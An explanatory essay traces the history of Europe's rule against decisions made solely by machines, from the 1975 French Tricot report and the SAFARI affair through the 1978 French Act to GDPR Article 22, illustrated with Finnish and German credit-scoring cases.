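# Why European data law first banned decisions made solely by machines

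## What does the rule forbid, and what did computers do when it was first written?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of information about people, restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person with no human involved. It applies when the decision matters to that person, such as the refusal of a loan or a job. The idea is much older than today's artificial intelligence. France enacted the first rule of this kind in January 1978, and the Union adopted a version of it in 1995.

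A Finnish case shows the kind of decision at issue. In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. When he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to justify the decision, then that it had relied on a credit score from an outside service. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the man had no record of unpaid debts, so the system scored him on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. It awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The application did not ask about his income, and Svea Ekonomi never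 looked into it.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice in 2018 and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. It ruled that the practice was discriminatory because of what went into the score. Article 22 concerns whether a human being weighed the application, so it can cover a lender whose score is perfectly fair but does not cover a clerk who discriminates by turning people down for speaking Finnish. The GDPR did not yet apply in 2015, but in 2019, after a different applicant had complained about Svea Ekonomi, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman found that the company's online credit service made automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, published the announcement as *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its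 practices* (2019).

Today, a lender generally may not leave such a refusal entirely to a machine. The preamble to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The GDPR allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a statute permits it or when the applicant explicitly consents. The Finnish Ombudsman treated Svea Ekonomi's service as necessary for a contract. Under that exception, the lender may automate the decision, but the applicant has the right to have a person consider his case, to give his side and to contest the outcome.

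He can also ask how the machine arrived at its answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of Union law, dealt with this in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the company must describe what it did so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. None of this entitles anyone to a loan, since an employee may read the file carefully and refuse again.

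Regulators still regularly deal with decisions like the Finnish one. Kirsi Pimiä, then Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, said in a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, that as far as her office knew, other lenders used similar scoring. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose algorithms had turned down credit card applications from several customers with good credit. According to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company was fined because it did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked for reasons.

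### The terms

Data protection law, which began in the 1970s, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The data subject is the person the data describe, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the Finnish case, the man is the data subject and Svea Ekonomi is a controller. His age and mother tongue are personal data even though neither is secret, which is one reason data protection covers more than privacy in the everyday sense.

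A profile is a description of a person's character, conduct or likely behaviour assembled from data. A credit score is a profile reduced to a single number, which represents a prediction. The prediction rests on an assumption that the Court of Justice spelled out in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a person will behave as others with comparable characteristics have behaved. Everything the Finnish scoring system held about the man was true, so the GDPR's requirement that organisations correct inaccurate data would not have helped him. He was complaining that the system judged him on facts about other people.

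The most important term is "solely automated decision", which means a decision about a person that a computer process settles without a human actually weighing the case. If a bank's system produces a score, and a loan officer reads it, asks for payslips and sometimes departs from it, the officer has made the decision with the computer's help. But if the officer has thirty seconds per file and no authority to depart from the score, the decision is solely automated, even though a human signs the letter. Under European regulators' guidance, as summarised in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), a controller cannot escape Article 22 by having someone rubber-stamp the machine's output without the authority or competence to change it.

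Real cases tend to fall somewhere between these two officers. In the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report on her from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions. But the German court that heard her case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a bank relies that heavily on the score, producing the score is already the decision. Treating it as mere preparation would have left a gap in the law, since the agency would have owed the woman no explanation and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

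### Four dates

The rule passed through four texts, to which later sections return one by one.

- **1975.** A French government commission on computing and freedoms delivers its report, known as the Tricot report after its general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot. It accepts computers that prepare decisions about people and warns against computers that take them.
- **6 January 1978.** France adopts its law on computing, files and freedoms (the 1978 Act). Article 2 contains the first ban.
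- **1995.** The European Union adopts Directive 95/46/EC (the 1995 Directive), which obliges all member states to have data protection laws. Article 15 carries the rule.
- **2016.** The Union replaces the Directive with the GDPR, which applies from May 2018. The rule becomes Article 22.

The first ban was thus French, and the 1978 Act set out what courts, officials and private organisations must not do. The Union's version was, from the start, an individual's right not to be subject to such a decision, and it had exceptions. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna note that the 1995 Directive already had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, and that the GDPR added consent. The difference in form mattered in practice because a right can mean that nothing happens until someone invokes it. Belgium wrote the Directive's rule into its own law as a prohibition, while Sweden gave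 people a chance to opt out. The CJEU settled the question for the GDPR in 2023, when it read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person objects.

The text may change again. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments agreed their position on amending the Union's data protection rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step was to negotiate with the European Parliament.

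### What the machines of the early 1970s did

When the French commission began work in November 1974, the only information on how much computing there was in France was a summary inventory of the public sector and a handful of separate studies. So the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) sent magistrates and officials to look at the police, the tax service, social security, banks and insurers, and more than sixty mayors filled in a questionnaire. It kept to the fields that seemed most relevant to freedoms, and much of its information came from the organisations that ran the files. Its figures are therefore incomplete, but they give a good idea of the scale of computing at the time.

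Computers were still new when the rule was first written. Apart from experiments, French organisations had used them in their administration for twenty years at most. The tax service was among the first to computerise, but it could not begin building an overall network until 1967. The national health insurance fund settled its computing plan in 1969 and the old-age insurance fund in 1974. The big computer files of the Paris public hospitals, the regional hospitals and the mother-and-child clinics were all less than ten years old, and most were less than five.

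The second thing is the distance between what existed and what was planned. The commission's figures for some of the largest files were these:

| File | State in 1974–75 | Planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxpayers (general identification file) | 14 million people on 1 January 1974 | Extension under way |
| Health insurance | 10 million insured people | 30 million |
| Employees' old-age insurance | Incomplete | 40 million accounts |
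| Voters | Computerisation to finish from 1975 | 30 million people |
| Plots of land (tax service) | Incomplete | 100 million plots |
| Gendarmerie search records | Transfer to computer in preparation | 400,000 cards |

Between 1970 and 1974, the number and value of computers in service more than doubled in the public sector and almost doubled in private firms. Banks, airlines, travel agencies and hotel chains were also exchanging more and more computerised messages between countries, and the manufacturers, especially IBM, were largely foreign.

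These machines did mostly clerical work, such as payroll. They stored a record for each person, found it again quickly, and did sums with it. The commission thought such files might raise no problem of freedom, because they apply precise general rules to objective facts and leave little or nothing to interpret. A payroll computer determines how much someone is paid each month with no human involved, but a human would have nothing to weigh. When the commission warned against leaving judgment to machines, it expressly set aside decisions that "must be automatic in any case".

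Administrations also chose their first tasks partly because they were easy to mechanise, and such tasks mostly required no judgement about people. For example, national files of vehicle registrations and driving licences followed a law of June 1970. *La compatibilité des systèmes*, a history of the computer's arrival in French administration, says officials picked these files because the work was easy to mechanise and because the prefectures, the police and road safety policymakers all had an interest in the result.

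Hardly any of these computers judged people, as far as the commission could find. It looked for specific, current cases in which computing had harmed someone's freedom and reported finding few. This evidence is indirect, since a machine might judge people without doing a harm that an inquiry would notice, but other observations in the report point the same way. Private agencies were already offering to warn employers about workers they ought to distrust, which is effectively profiling, but they did it without automated files. Plans to use computers even to prepare economic and social decisions were more advanced than actual practice, notably in France. Banking came closest to judging people by computer. The commission's own investigators were uneasy at how efficiently lenders could now track bad customers, as information about them multiplied and spread almost at once, and wondered whether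 the system should be left imperfect enough to allow a second chance.

Writing in the future tense, the commission described a case very similar to the Finnish borrower's, in which a businessman's application for credit fails after a computer has processed it using a program he does not know and data he could not check.

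## What did the French inquiry of 1975 fear?

The commission that imagined this businessman was created because of a scandal over a plan to file every French person under a single number. Its members took up the question of machine judgment later, in the course of their work.

### SAFARI

France's national statistics institute, INSEE, keeps a register of everyone born in the country and gives each person a thirteen-digit number. The digits record sex, year and month of birth, place of birth, and order among the births there that month. *Éléments pour une histoire du « numéro de sécurité sociale »* (Gérard Lang, 2018) traces the number to René Carmille, an army controller who devised it in 1934 to speed up mobilisation. His service began compiling the register in 1941, during the Occupation. The social security funds adopted the number in 1946, so the French came to know it as the social security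 number.

In March 1970 INSEE announced in its monthly magazine that it would put the register on computer. One advantage, according to the article, was that the number could at last serve as a citizen's sole identifier in all his dealings with the administration. By 1973 the project was called *Système automatisé pour les fichiers administratifs et le répertoire des individus*, or SAFARI. Lang holds the Interior Ministry responsible for this unfortunate name, while André Vitalis, an early critic, attributed it to INSEE in *Informatique & libertés* (1976).

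The register itself held little beyond names, sex, and the date and place of birth. But if every ministry used the same number, Vitalis explained, someone could combine everything the state had stored about a person, from school and military service to medical and tax records. He also complained that the institute had built the system in secret. This was not quite right, since a statistics magazine had published an article on it in 1970, but that hardly amounted to a public debate. The Commission Informatique et libertés later found that the register rested on a "very uncertain" legal basis, two decrees of 1946 and 1947, and that the administration had created other files at least as important without any legal act.

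In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* ran an article by Philippe Boucher under the headline "SAFARI ou la chasse aux Français" (SAFARI, or the hunt for the French). On 29 March the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, issued a circular temporarily forbidding new links between different ministries' computer systems, and he asked the justice minister to form a commission. A presidential decree of 8 November 1974 gave the commission its formal mandate and six months to propose measures.

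Bernard Chenot, vice-president of the Conseil d'État (the government's legal adviser and France's highest administrative court), chaired the inquiry, and Bernard Tricot, a member of the same body, was general rapporteur. Eight of the twelve members were judges, members of the Conseil d'État, practising lawyers or law professors. The other four were the head of the national institute for computing research, the governor of the Bank of France, a senior industry official and a cancer specialist. Most of the members judged cases or taught others to, which may help to explain what they came to worry about.

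The commission was less alarmed by SAFARI than the press was. Messmer's circular dealt with connections between systems, but the commission thought it a mistake to focus on the lines that join computers, since a clerk could combine two files by carrying a reel of magnetic tape from one machine to another. Banning the common number would not achieve much either, because nearly all the large public files on individuals contained names and postal addresses, and software already on the market could match very dissimilar files, with results that specialists called excellent. The commission hesitated, aware that the United States had refused a national number, but recommended no general ban. It conceded that the more services share a number, the easier it becomes to link their files and the more they will want to. It proposed a separate number for health records, chiefly to remind staff that only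 a few qualified people should see them.

### From files to decisions

The decree referred to privacy, individual liberties and public liberties, and the commission interpreted these terms as broadly as possible. It argued that if Parliament protected only private life, Parliament would easily satisfy its liberal conscience while leaving at risk the rights of workers, business owners, trade unions and citizens in public life.

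The commission also looked beyond files on named people to decisions based on computer calculations. The businessman who cannot get credit is one of four examples in the same passage. In another, managers tell a works council that according to the computer a plant has to close. The inhabitants of a valley learn that computers have picked it as the best site for a dangerous factory. Employees find that a national plan, based on calculations they know little or nothing about, has capped their pay rise. The commission asked whether all these people would feel entirely free. Only the businessman need have a file in his name, but all of them have to live with the result of a calculation they cannot examine. This can happen without any leak, link between ministries or error in the data.

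The commission's argument against linked files also concerned how decisions are made. It reasoned that a government department needs only the information the law allows it to weigh in a decision, and that a department given more will be tempted to weigh that too. A school record that reaches a tax office therefore breaches privacy and also threatens the fairness of the office's decisions.

A popular idea was to protect people by listing sensitive facts that nobody may record. The commission kept its own list short, covering only racial origin, political, philosophical and religious opinions, and offences wiped out by an amnesty or the passage of time. It had little faith in longer lists because a computer can combine harmless facts into very revealing ones and use the output of one run as data for the next. As computing progressed, more would depend on what programs made of the data, so the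 commission wanted people to have access to derived results as well as the original entries. An applicant with a credit score, for example, could see the score and the age and address that went into it.

Nearly all of the commission's fears concerned the future. It had found few actual abuses, and attributed this partly to the administration's old habits. Officials guarded tax and medical secrets, and each ministry thought first of its own needs, which slowed the exchange of information. Some findings even counted against the commission's fears. Large projects tended to shrink once somebody had to pay for them, and computerisation often led offices to hold less information about each person, though they processed it far more often. The commission said that, because its duty was to be vigilant, it would rather err by being a little too pessimistic. Two years later, the parliamentary papers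 on the bill showed much the same division between present and future concerns. According to Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, legislators feared the database itself, while automated decisions still belonged to a future scenario.

### What the computer would do to judgment

The computer's reputation for making no mistakes disturbed the commission. It agreed that the machines seldom fail, and that a suitable program can spot contradictions and implausible entries. But reasoning can be formally correct and still be false, biased or legally indefensible, and a computer following such reasoning has "no capacity for astonishment". A loan officer told to mark a man down for his mother tongue might find the instruction odd.

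The results would still carry authority, partly because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is now called automation bias. The commission also argued that those who consult a supposedly infallible machine will generally have an interest in citing its authority, presumably because this makes their decision harder to dispute. This was a plausible guess, but the commission gave no example of a bank or ministry that had done so.

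The commission's next argument is weaker. It wrote that computers sort situations and people into categories because all computing comes down to combinations of yes and no. This does not follow, since a machine that works in yes and no can store a person's income to the centime, and a paper form with four boxes sorts people just as crudely. The commission partly recognised this. It called categorising a tendency that modern civilisation already had and that computers would strengthen, and it described a specialist refining his questions to the machine step by step, so that the machine seemed to come closer to the human being.

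The inquiry put the point better much later in its report, in a passage on teaching. It said that to computerise is to automate, and so to follow a model, and that this is fully effective and just only if the model and its variants can deal with every case. On this account, the problem is that the model may not fit a person its designers did not think of, and finer categories do not help him if none of them covers the fact that matters.

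The later ban seems to descend from a passage of only a few lines. The commission wrote that however refined the machine, some nuances will always lie outside it because they belong to feeling, to morality and to *l'esprit de finesse*, Pascal's term for understanding that grasps a matter without reducing it to steps. It considered computing useful if a person used it to inform and prepare a decision, not to make it, and actually exercised judgment before deciding. Relying on it entirely to assess human situations would be a *démission*, a resignation or abdication.

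The word "effectively" excludes an official who signs whatever the machine produces. The exception for decisions that must be automatic is loose, because the commission did not say who determines which decisions those are.

These few lines also contain two different reasons, which the commission did not separate. The first is that a computer will miss things a person would notice. The second is that a person who abdicates a decision fails in a duty. If computers turned out to judge better than officials, the first reason would no longer hold, but someone who thinks a judge owes the accused his own judgment would still object. The word "always" shows how sure the commission was of the first reason, and perhaps it saw no need to ask whether the second was enough on its own.

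### Labels and power

The commission also feared that computers would make it harder to leave the past behind. Labels had once been rarer and vaguer, and people could shed them. Computers made it easy to keep everything, so difficulties at birth, childhood illnesses, pranks and failures at school could all go into a file and follow a person through life. Some of this was already under way. *Le système GAMIN* describes a health ministry circular of 13 June 1973 that told prefects and health officials how the ministry meant to process infants' health certificates by computer.

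The commission suspected that if people knew that nothing important about them was ever forgotten, they might lose some of their capacity to start afresh, and with it their most intimate sense of freedom. Its remedy was to erase data once they had served their purpose, and it used the phrase *droit à l'oubli*, the right to be forgotten, which European lawyers were still arguing about forty years later. But it also wanted organisations to keep the data behind a decision, so that those affected could check it. These aims conflict, because a bank that erases a bad debt after five years can no longer show why it refused a loan in the fourth. The commission therefore made preservation the rule and erasure the exception where a person's secrets or right to be forgotten required it.

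The commission's remaining worry was who would own the machines. Computers were expensive and needed skilled staff and large amounts of data, so they served the state, big cities, banks, insurers and large firms before anyone else. The commission noted that a user need not buy or rent a computer, and that the technology would probably become more widely available, but it expected the advantage to stay with those who had the most money, skill and information. When it summed up the dangers, it named heavier social control and greater inequality, but not privacy.

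When a bank refuses someone credit, it has the program, the data and staff who understand both, while the applicant has only a letter. Having a human decide does not in itself change that, since the human works for the bank.

### The court with the bad record

The commission's best example comes from its discussion of statistical secrecy. It feared that surveys were becoming so detailed that an official who knew only which group a person belonged to could form a precise and convincing picture of him that might be wrong in his case. The lender in the Finnish case later scored its applicant in this way.

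Computers were already producing profiles of this kind for one group, doctors. The health insurance system analysed the prescriptions it received and used the resulting activity profiles to control spending. This is the closest example in the report to a working computer that assessed people's conduct, though the commission did not suggest that the computer did more than describe it. The commission observed that the same technique could measure the work of a court or an individual judge.

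Suppose the figures show that higher courts have often overturned a court's judgments in recent years. The court may be incompetent. But its judgments may have been correct when given, and the higher courts may have changed their case law since. Or the court may have tried a reading of the law that the higher courts rejected but that may yet become accepted. The figures would be accurate in all three cases, so someone has to read the judgments to tell which it is.

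The commission concluded that computing must never, on its own, allow a passage from quantity to quality. It insisted that a human being should always make a serious examination before anyone drew consequences from statistics about human behaviour. This is stricter than the passage about preparing and taking decisions, because it requires the person to examine the case itself and not just review the statistics. It is also a better argument than the one about feeling and finesse, because it makes no claim about what machines can never do. It relies only on the observation that a count of outcomes leaves out the reasons for them. That objection would not apply in the same way to a computer that could read the judgments, but no one was offering such a computer in 1975.

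### The minister and the model

In its last chapter, the commission described a subtler loss of control, which occurs even when a person makes the decision. It involved what was then called systems analysis. Specialists gather the factors that seem to govern a complicated situation, write equations relating them, and build a model that shows within minutes or hours what would follow from each possible choice. Planners had built such models for urban transport, river basins and new towns, and recently for the world's energy and food.

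The commission knew that a model may omit something important, that its projections are shaky, and that its equations may give a false exactness to causes nobody understands well. It also explained how people come to forget these weaknesses in practice. Specialists learn so much about the subject while building a model that their partners soon regard them as more competent than anyone else. The model quickly produces many figures, and the minister or mayor who has to decide usually cannot examine how it works. They have only common sense to set against what looks like a great deal of science. Power therefore passes to the builders, even though the minister still signs the decision. The commission called it an abuse of power if the builders had quietly shaped the program to favour one option.

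In the passage on abdication, a person hands his judgment to a machine, but here he loses it to other people, who may not intend to take it and whom nobody appointed to decide. The commission admitted it had no French experience to draw on. It recommended that decision-makers treat a model as one tool among others and never rely on its conclusions alone. Builders would have to disclose their data and the reasoning behind their programs. Where a decision affected public or private freedoms, the officials responsible would have to declare that they had used such a model and be ready to answer questions from experts.

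### No ban among the proposals

The proposals at the end of the Tricot report include a largely independent supervisory body, public notice of official files, a rule that data must serve a legitimate purpose, a right to see and contest one's data, and a right to criticise the models computers use to process it. None of the proposals would forbid a computer from making a decision about a person.

The chapters where a ban would most naturally appear do not contain one either. The fourth sets out who may set up a file and how. The fifth covers access and lets people have inaccurate or improperly held data corrected or removed, which would not have helped the Finnish borrower. The sixth prohibits recording certain facts and also contains the example of the court, where the commission wrote that it could "only recommend prudence" and insist on human examination. The commission came nearest to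 a rule in the seventh chapter. It said health data should stay out of the large data banks because only human judgment should weigh them against other considerations. It also wanted employers who used computers to manage staff, or even to prepare redundancies, to consult their works councils about how much the system would settle automatically and how much people would assess case by case.

The commission held back because it wanted to prohibit as little as possible in advance, and one reason was that it expected technical rules to date quickly. It said in its conclusion that it had drawn up few rules of substance and had preferred procedures. Someone may still have been drafting a ban at the time, since the report mentions in passing a draft bill, which the volume does not reproduce. The government put a ban in its bill the next year. Lang reports that the justice minister, Alain Peyrefitte,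 called the resulting 1978 Act the report's *fille naturelle*, which means a natural daughter and, in French, also one born out of wedlock.

### A critic in Nantes

Vitalis published his criticism in December 1976, in the bulletin of an institute for mathematics teaching. The existing laws in Sweden, the United States and West Germany aimed to protect privacy. He thought that treating the subject as a matter of privacy posed the problem badly and led to fragile solutions.

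He argued that privacy covers two different demands. A wealthy person who wants to hide his finances from the tax office and a trade unionist who does not want the state to know his opinions both appeal to privacy. The first demand obstructs social policy, while the second defends equal rights, and a law that protects privacy as such does not distinguish between them. He also did not think protection could depend on how intimate a fact is. A single fact is worth almost nothing, and the danger comes from combining many, so he considered a common identifier more dangerous than collecting the most intimate details. On this point he was much more critical of SAFARI than the commission had been.

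Vitalis was just as sceptical about the right of access. He quoted the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, who had warned that a government could use such a right as an alibi, leaving the individual in a game "that he can only lose" against large organisations. The criticism also applied to the commission, which had given access a whole chapter. Vitalis said the conventional part of its proposals had the same faults as the foreign laws.

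Otherwise he admired the report. The commission had recognised that computers threatened the balance of power in society, and it proposed that employees and other affected groups help supervise them. He agreed with the commission that privacy was too narrow a frame, so his main objection applies more to the foreign laws than to the Tricot report. But he thought the commission had not gone far enough. Somebody has to decide what counts as a datum before a computer can process it, so he thought consultation would trap people inside the categories of those in charge. The trade union confederation CGT already published a price index that seldom matched INSEE's, and nobody agreed on who was unemployed. People therefore needed the right to put forward data of their own as well as to check other people's. Someone refused a loan could then presumably dispute what the lender had chosen to measure,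 which goes further than correcting an entry or asking for a human to look at the file.

According to Vitalis, the report drew hardly any reaction when it came out in September 1975, as if people noticed these problems only when an event such as SAFARI brought them up. Where computers helped to make decisions, he asked for the widest possible access to the data and the programs, but he did not pursue the idea that a human being should have the last word.

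## How did the French Parliament turn a warning into a ban?

On 9 August 1976, eleven months after the Tricot report came out, the French government introduced bill no. 2516 on computing and freedoms. Article 2 turned the report's few lines on abdication into a rule that no court or public administration could base a decision solely on automated processing if the decision involved an assessment of human conduct. The rule was still in Article 2 of the 1978 Act, but by then Parliament had rewritten most of the article.

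### The two wordings

| | Bill of August 1976 | Act of January 1978 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to obey | Courts and administrations | Courts, administrations and private decision-makers |
| Which decisions | Those that involve an assessment of human conduct | The same |
| Which computing | Any automated processing of information | Processing that gives "a definition of the profile or personality" of the person |
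| How far the decision may rest on it | Not solely | Courts: not at all. Everyone else: not solely |

The phrase about human conduct (*une appréciation sur un comportement humain*) separates these decisions from the ones a computer may make alone, a distinction the 1975 inquiry had left open. A computer may calculate a pension, for instance, because the calculation does not assess anyone's conduct. Other decisions are harder to classify. Checking whether a claimant earns too much for a benefit is arithmetic, but deciding whether he has seriously looked for work means judging his conduct. A bank that predicts a borrower will not repay a loan is probably assessing conduct too, although the conduct has not happened yet.

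Extending the ban to private decisions brought in banks, insurers, employers and landlords. Article 2 of the Act makes no exception for people who consent or for decisions that a contract requires. It also applies however minor the decision, so it covers a shop's refusal to open an account as well as a refused mortgage.

For courts, Parliament removed the word *seul* (sole), so a judge may not use an automated profile even as one ground among several. Djeffal says this outlaws even systems that merely support a judge's decision, but that reading goes a little further than the wording. A judge may still let a computer search the case law or add up the days a defendant has spent in custody, since neither describes what sort of person the defendant is.

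The condition about profiles is the puzzling change, because it makes the rule narrower. It may follow from the stricter rule for courts. If Parliament had only struck out *seul* ("sole"), no court could have relied on any automated processing to assess someone's conduct, and a judge could hardly have convicted an embezzler on the evidence of a bank's computerised ledger. The rule for courts therefore needed some limit on the kind of processing it covered. But Parliament also put this limit into the paragraph on administrative and private decisions, where the word "sole" already limited the rule, so there it only reduces protection.

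### From one chamber to the other

The National Assembly, the lower house, passed the bill on the evening of 5 October 1977, and the Senate passed it with changes on 17 November. Article 2 of the Senate's version, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), has the exact wording that became law. The document prints only the word *conforme* for articles the senators left unchanged. It prints Article 2 in full, so they must have altered something in it. Article 3, which gives people a right to know how a computer reached its result, is marked *conforme*, so its wording was final by the time the Assembly voted.

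The Senate's document records what the senators adopted but not the amendments or who moved them, so it does not show which of the three changes to Article 2 began in the Senate and which the Assembly had already made. A bill that the Communist senators filed on 25 October, between the two votes, weakly suggests that the extension to private decisions began in the Senate. Its ban covered only courts and administrations, and if the Assembly had already extended the government's ban to private firms, it would be odd for the Communists to propose a narrower one. But they may have copied the clause from the 1976 bill without checking what had become of it.

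The later readings did not change the ban. In its opening chapter, the Sénat's text of 19 December deals only with two articles of definitions, so the deputies had evidently accepted Article 2 as the senators wrote it. The chambers still disagreed about the rest of the bill. The Sénat's record of the rejection shows that the Senate refused to adopt the bill at the joint committee stage on 21 December. The same day, it adopted the version that the Assembly had passed at its third reading. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) gives this final text.

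The make-up of the new supervisory authority, the national commission on computing and freedoms (CNIL), also changed in those last weeks. The Senate's November version reserved seats for an academic, a practising lawyer, a journalist and a representative of the medical profession. The final Act omits these seats and includes three members appointed by government decree. According to the CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980), the Act did not apply in full until 1 January 1980.

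### The insurers' file

The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1977) for the sitting of 5 October shows how far apart the deputies were on whether private computing was a danger at all. Under the bill, a ministry that wanted to process information about named people needed a regulation, and the CNIL had to give its opinion beforehand. A company only had to file a declaration. Raymond Forni, a Socialist, moved an amendment to abolish this difference. He pointed out that an employer could build a file on its staff without asking for the CNIL's opinion or authorisation.

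Alain Peyrefitte, the justice minister, replied that every foreign law so far made the same distinction. He said public files were more dangerous because they could reach furthest into a person's life and because the state could link them. He argued that private owners could not create their own SAFARI, with one identifier for everybody, so their files would stay scattered and there was little to fear from them.

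Forni answered with the example of a file that insurance companies had on motorists. When someone applied for cover, he said, the company looked them up on a terminal and saw their convictions, missed or late payments and any other incidents in their history as a customer. A week earlier, one of his constituents had complained that the information on him made it practically impossible to get a policy from the company he had chosen. The Assembly rejected the amendment.

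Forni had the stronger argument, since a file that insurance companies run for their own use is not scattered in the way Peyrefitte meant. His constituent's situation is also closer to the Finnish borrower's than that of anyone in the SAFARI affair. But Article 2, even in its final form, would probably not have helped the man. A list of convictions and late payments is not obviously a profile, and presumably an employee looked at the screen and made the decision. Article 30 of the Act reserves the automated processing of offences and convictions mainly for courts and public authorities, but it lets insurance companies process certain information about drivers themselves, under the CNIL's supervision, until the state's own file of drivers is ready.

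Forni lost on prior control, but six weeks later Article 2 was extended to cover private decisions. The rule mattered more for a bank than for a ministry, because a bank faced less control before it started. If the CNIL objected to a ministry's plans, the government could override it only by a decree that the Conseil d'État had approved. A bank could start as soon as it had the receipt for its declaration, which the CNIL had to issue without delay.

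### The Communist alternative

The preamble to the Communist bill praises computing as a potential instrument of freedom and democracy, then attacks the government's bill as a way to give large companies the automated processing they wanted and strengthen an authoritarian regime. The bill's three named sponsors, Lederman, Rosette and Ooghe (1977), also gave a reason for a ban in *Proposition de loi sur les libertés, les fichiers et l'informatique*. They argued that someone who knows a person only through a computer may see him through a mass of unrelated data, and so form a stereotyped image that contradicts what he is really like. The 1975 inquiry had given much the same warning about statistics.

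Their Article 4 forbids courts and administrations from basing an assessment of conduct solely on automated processing, and contains no condition about profiles. The ban did not cover businesses, even though the party accused the government of serving big business. To restrain employers, the party proposed letting works councils refuse any processing of staff data and bring in a computer expert at the company's expense. This might have done more for employees than Article 2, because a council could have stopped a system before it judged anyone, but it would not have helped a bank's customers, who have no council.

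### Thyraud's reasons

Jacques Thyraud reported on the government's bill for the Senate's law committee. In Djeffal's account, he looked at other countries' practices, particularly "crime coefficients" in the United States, presumably estimates of how likely a person was to offend. He saw a risk that decisions would lose their "humane character", though he acknowledged that human decisions could be "fallible". He also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially when a decision required interpreting the law.

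The crime coefficient in the American example is exactly what the paragraph on courts keeps out of a judgment. That example may be why the senators were willing to be so strict there.

A legislator who admits that people err cannot rely as heavily as the inquiry did on the superiority of human judgment, and so has to rely more on humane character and responsibility. "Humane character" is vague. It could mean that the person hearing the case can show mercy or see that a rule does not fit. If it means only that a human being decides, it repeats the ban without justifying it.

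The point about responsibility is stronger. A judge must give reasons for a sentence, and a higher court can find fault with them. If he adopts a computer's answer, he can say he followed the machine, and the programmer can say he never decided the case. The problem is worse when the law needs interpreting. Suppose a benefit stops when the claimant lives with a partner. Somebody has to decide whether a lodger who shares the meals and the bills is a partner. A programmer who settles this with a definition in the code has interpreted the law in advance for every claimant, though no one appointed him to do so.

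None of this explains the condition about profiles. An official can hide behind a computer's list of missed appointments as easily as behind a description of someone's personality. Nor does it fully explain why judges may not use a profile as one ground among several, since a judge who weighs a score against other evidence is not hiding behind it. Perhaps the senators suspected that judges would rely on the score more than they admitted. Or they may have thought that a court should judge what a defendant did and disregard a computer's description of what kind of person he is. Djeffal's summary does not indicate which reason they had.

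### The right to know the reasoning

Article 3 of the Act gives every person the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone uses the results against them. Under this article, the businessman in the Tricot report could have examined the data and reasoning that led to the loss of his credit.

The right in Article 3 to learn the computer's reasoning belongs with the ban partly because the ban is hard to enforce without it. Someone turned down by a bank cannot tell from its letter whether an employee considered his application. If he learns what the computer did with his data and finds that the refusal follows from it exactly, he has some evidence that nobody weighed the case. This is not proof, because Article 3 does not cover the employee's reasoning.

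The right also applies where the ban does not. A person claiming it does not have to show that the decision assessed his conduct, that the computer produced a profile or that the decision was based solely on the result. A pensioner can use it to challenge a miscalculated pension. Read literally, it does not require the data to be about the person claiming it. Employees whose plant closed because of a computer's calculation, another of the inquiry's examples, might therefore have claimed it too, if a court had accepted that management was relying on the result against them.

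The Act's ordinary right of access is narrower. Under Articles 34 to 36, people can find out whether an organisation's files include them, obtain the entries in plain language, and have them corrected if they are inaccurate, incomplete, ambiguous or out of date. If an entry is disputed, the organisation generally has to prove that it is right, unless the person supplied it or agreed to its being supplied. Article 3 would have let someone like the Finnish borrower find out that he had lost points for his sex and mother tongue, and object. But the Act is much less definite about what the organisation must do next. Article 36 obliges it to correct a wrong entry, and the chapter on access contains no similar duty to change faulty reasoning.

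Lederman and colleagues proposed the same right for processing "automated or not". An applicant could then have asked how a clerk with a card index had reached his conclusion. The wording that became law limits the right to automated processing. That limit makes sense if the worry is that people defer to computers, but less sense if it is that organisations refuse people without explanation.

### Three cases under both wordings

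Suppose a judge about to sentence a burglar receives a computer's estimate that the man has a 70 per cent chance of reoffending. Under the 1976 bill, the judge could have relied on the estimate as long as something else also supported the sentence. A criminal file nearly always contains something else, such as earlier convictions or what the defendant said at the hearing, so the rule would seldom have made a difference. Under the Act, the judge may not rely on the estimate at all. The defence would have the better argument even if a prosecutor objected that a single number does not define a personality, because the Act refers to a "profile or personality" and Thyraud had crime coefficients in mind.

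The Act still has a gap. It forbids the judge to base the sentence on the estimate, but does not forbid him to read it. If he reads it and then gives four years instead of three, his written reasons need not mention it. A probation officer might also consult the estimate and then recommend prison in his own words. If the judge followed that recommendation, the sentence would depend indirectly on the estimate, and Article 2 does not specify whether that is forbidden.

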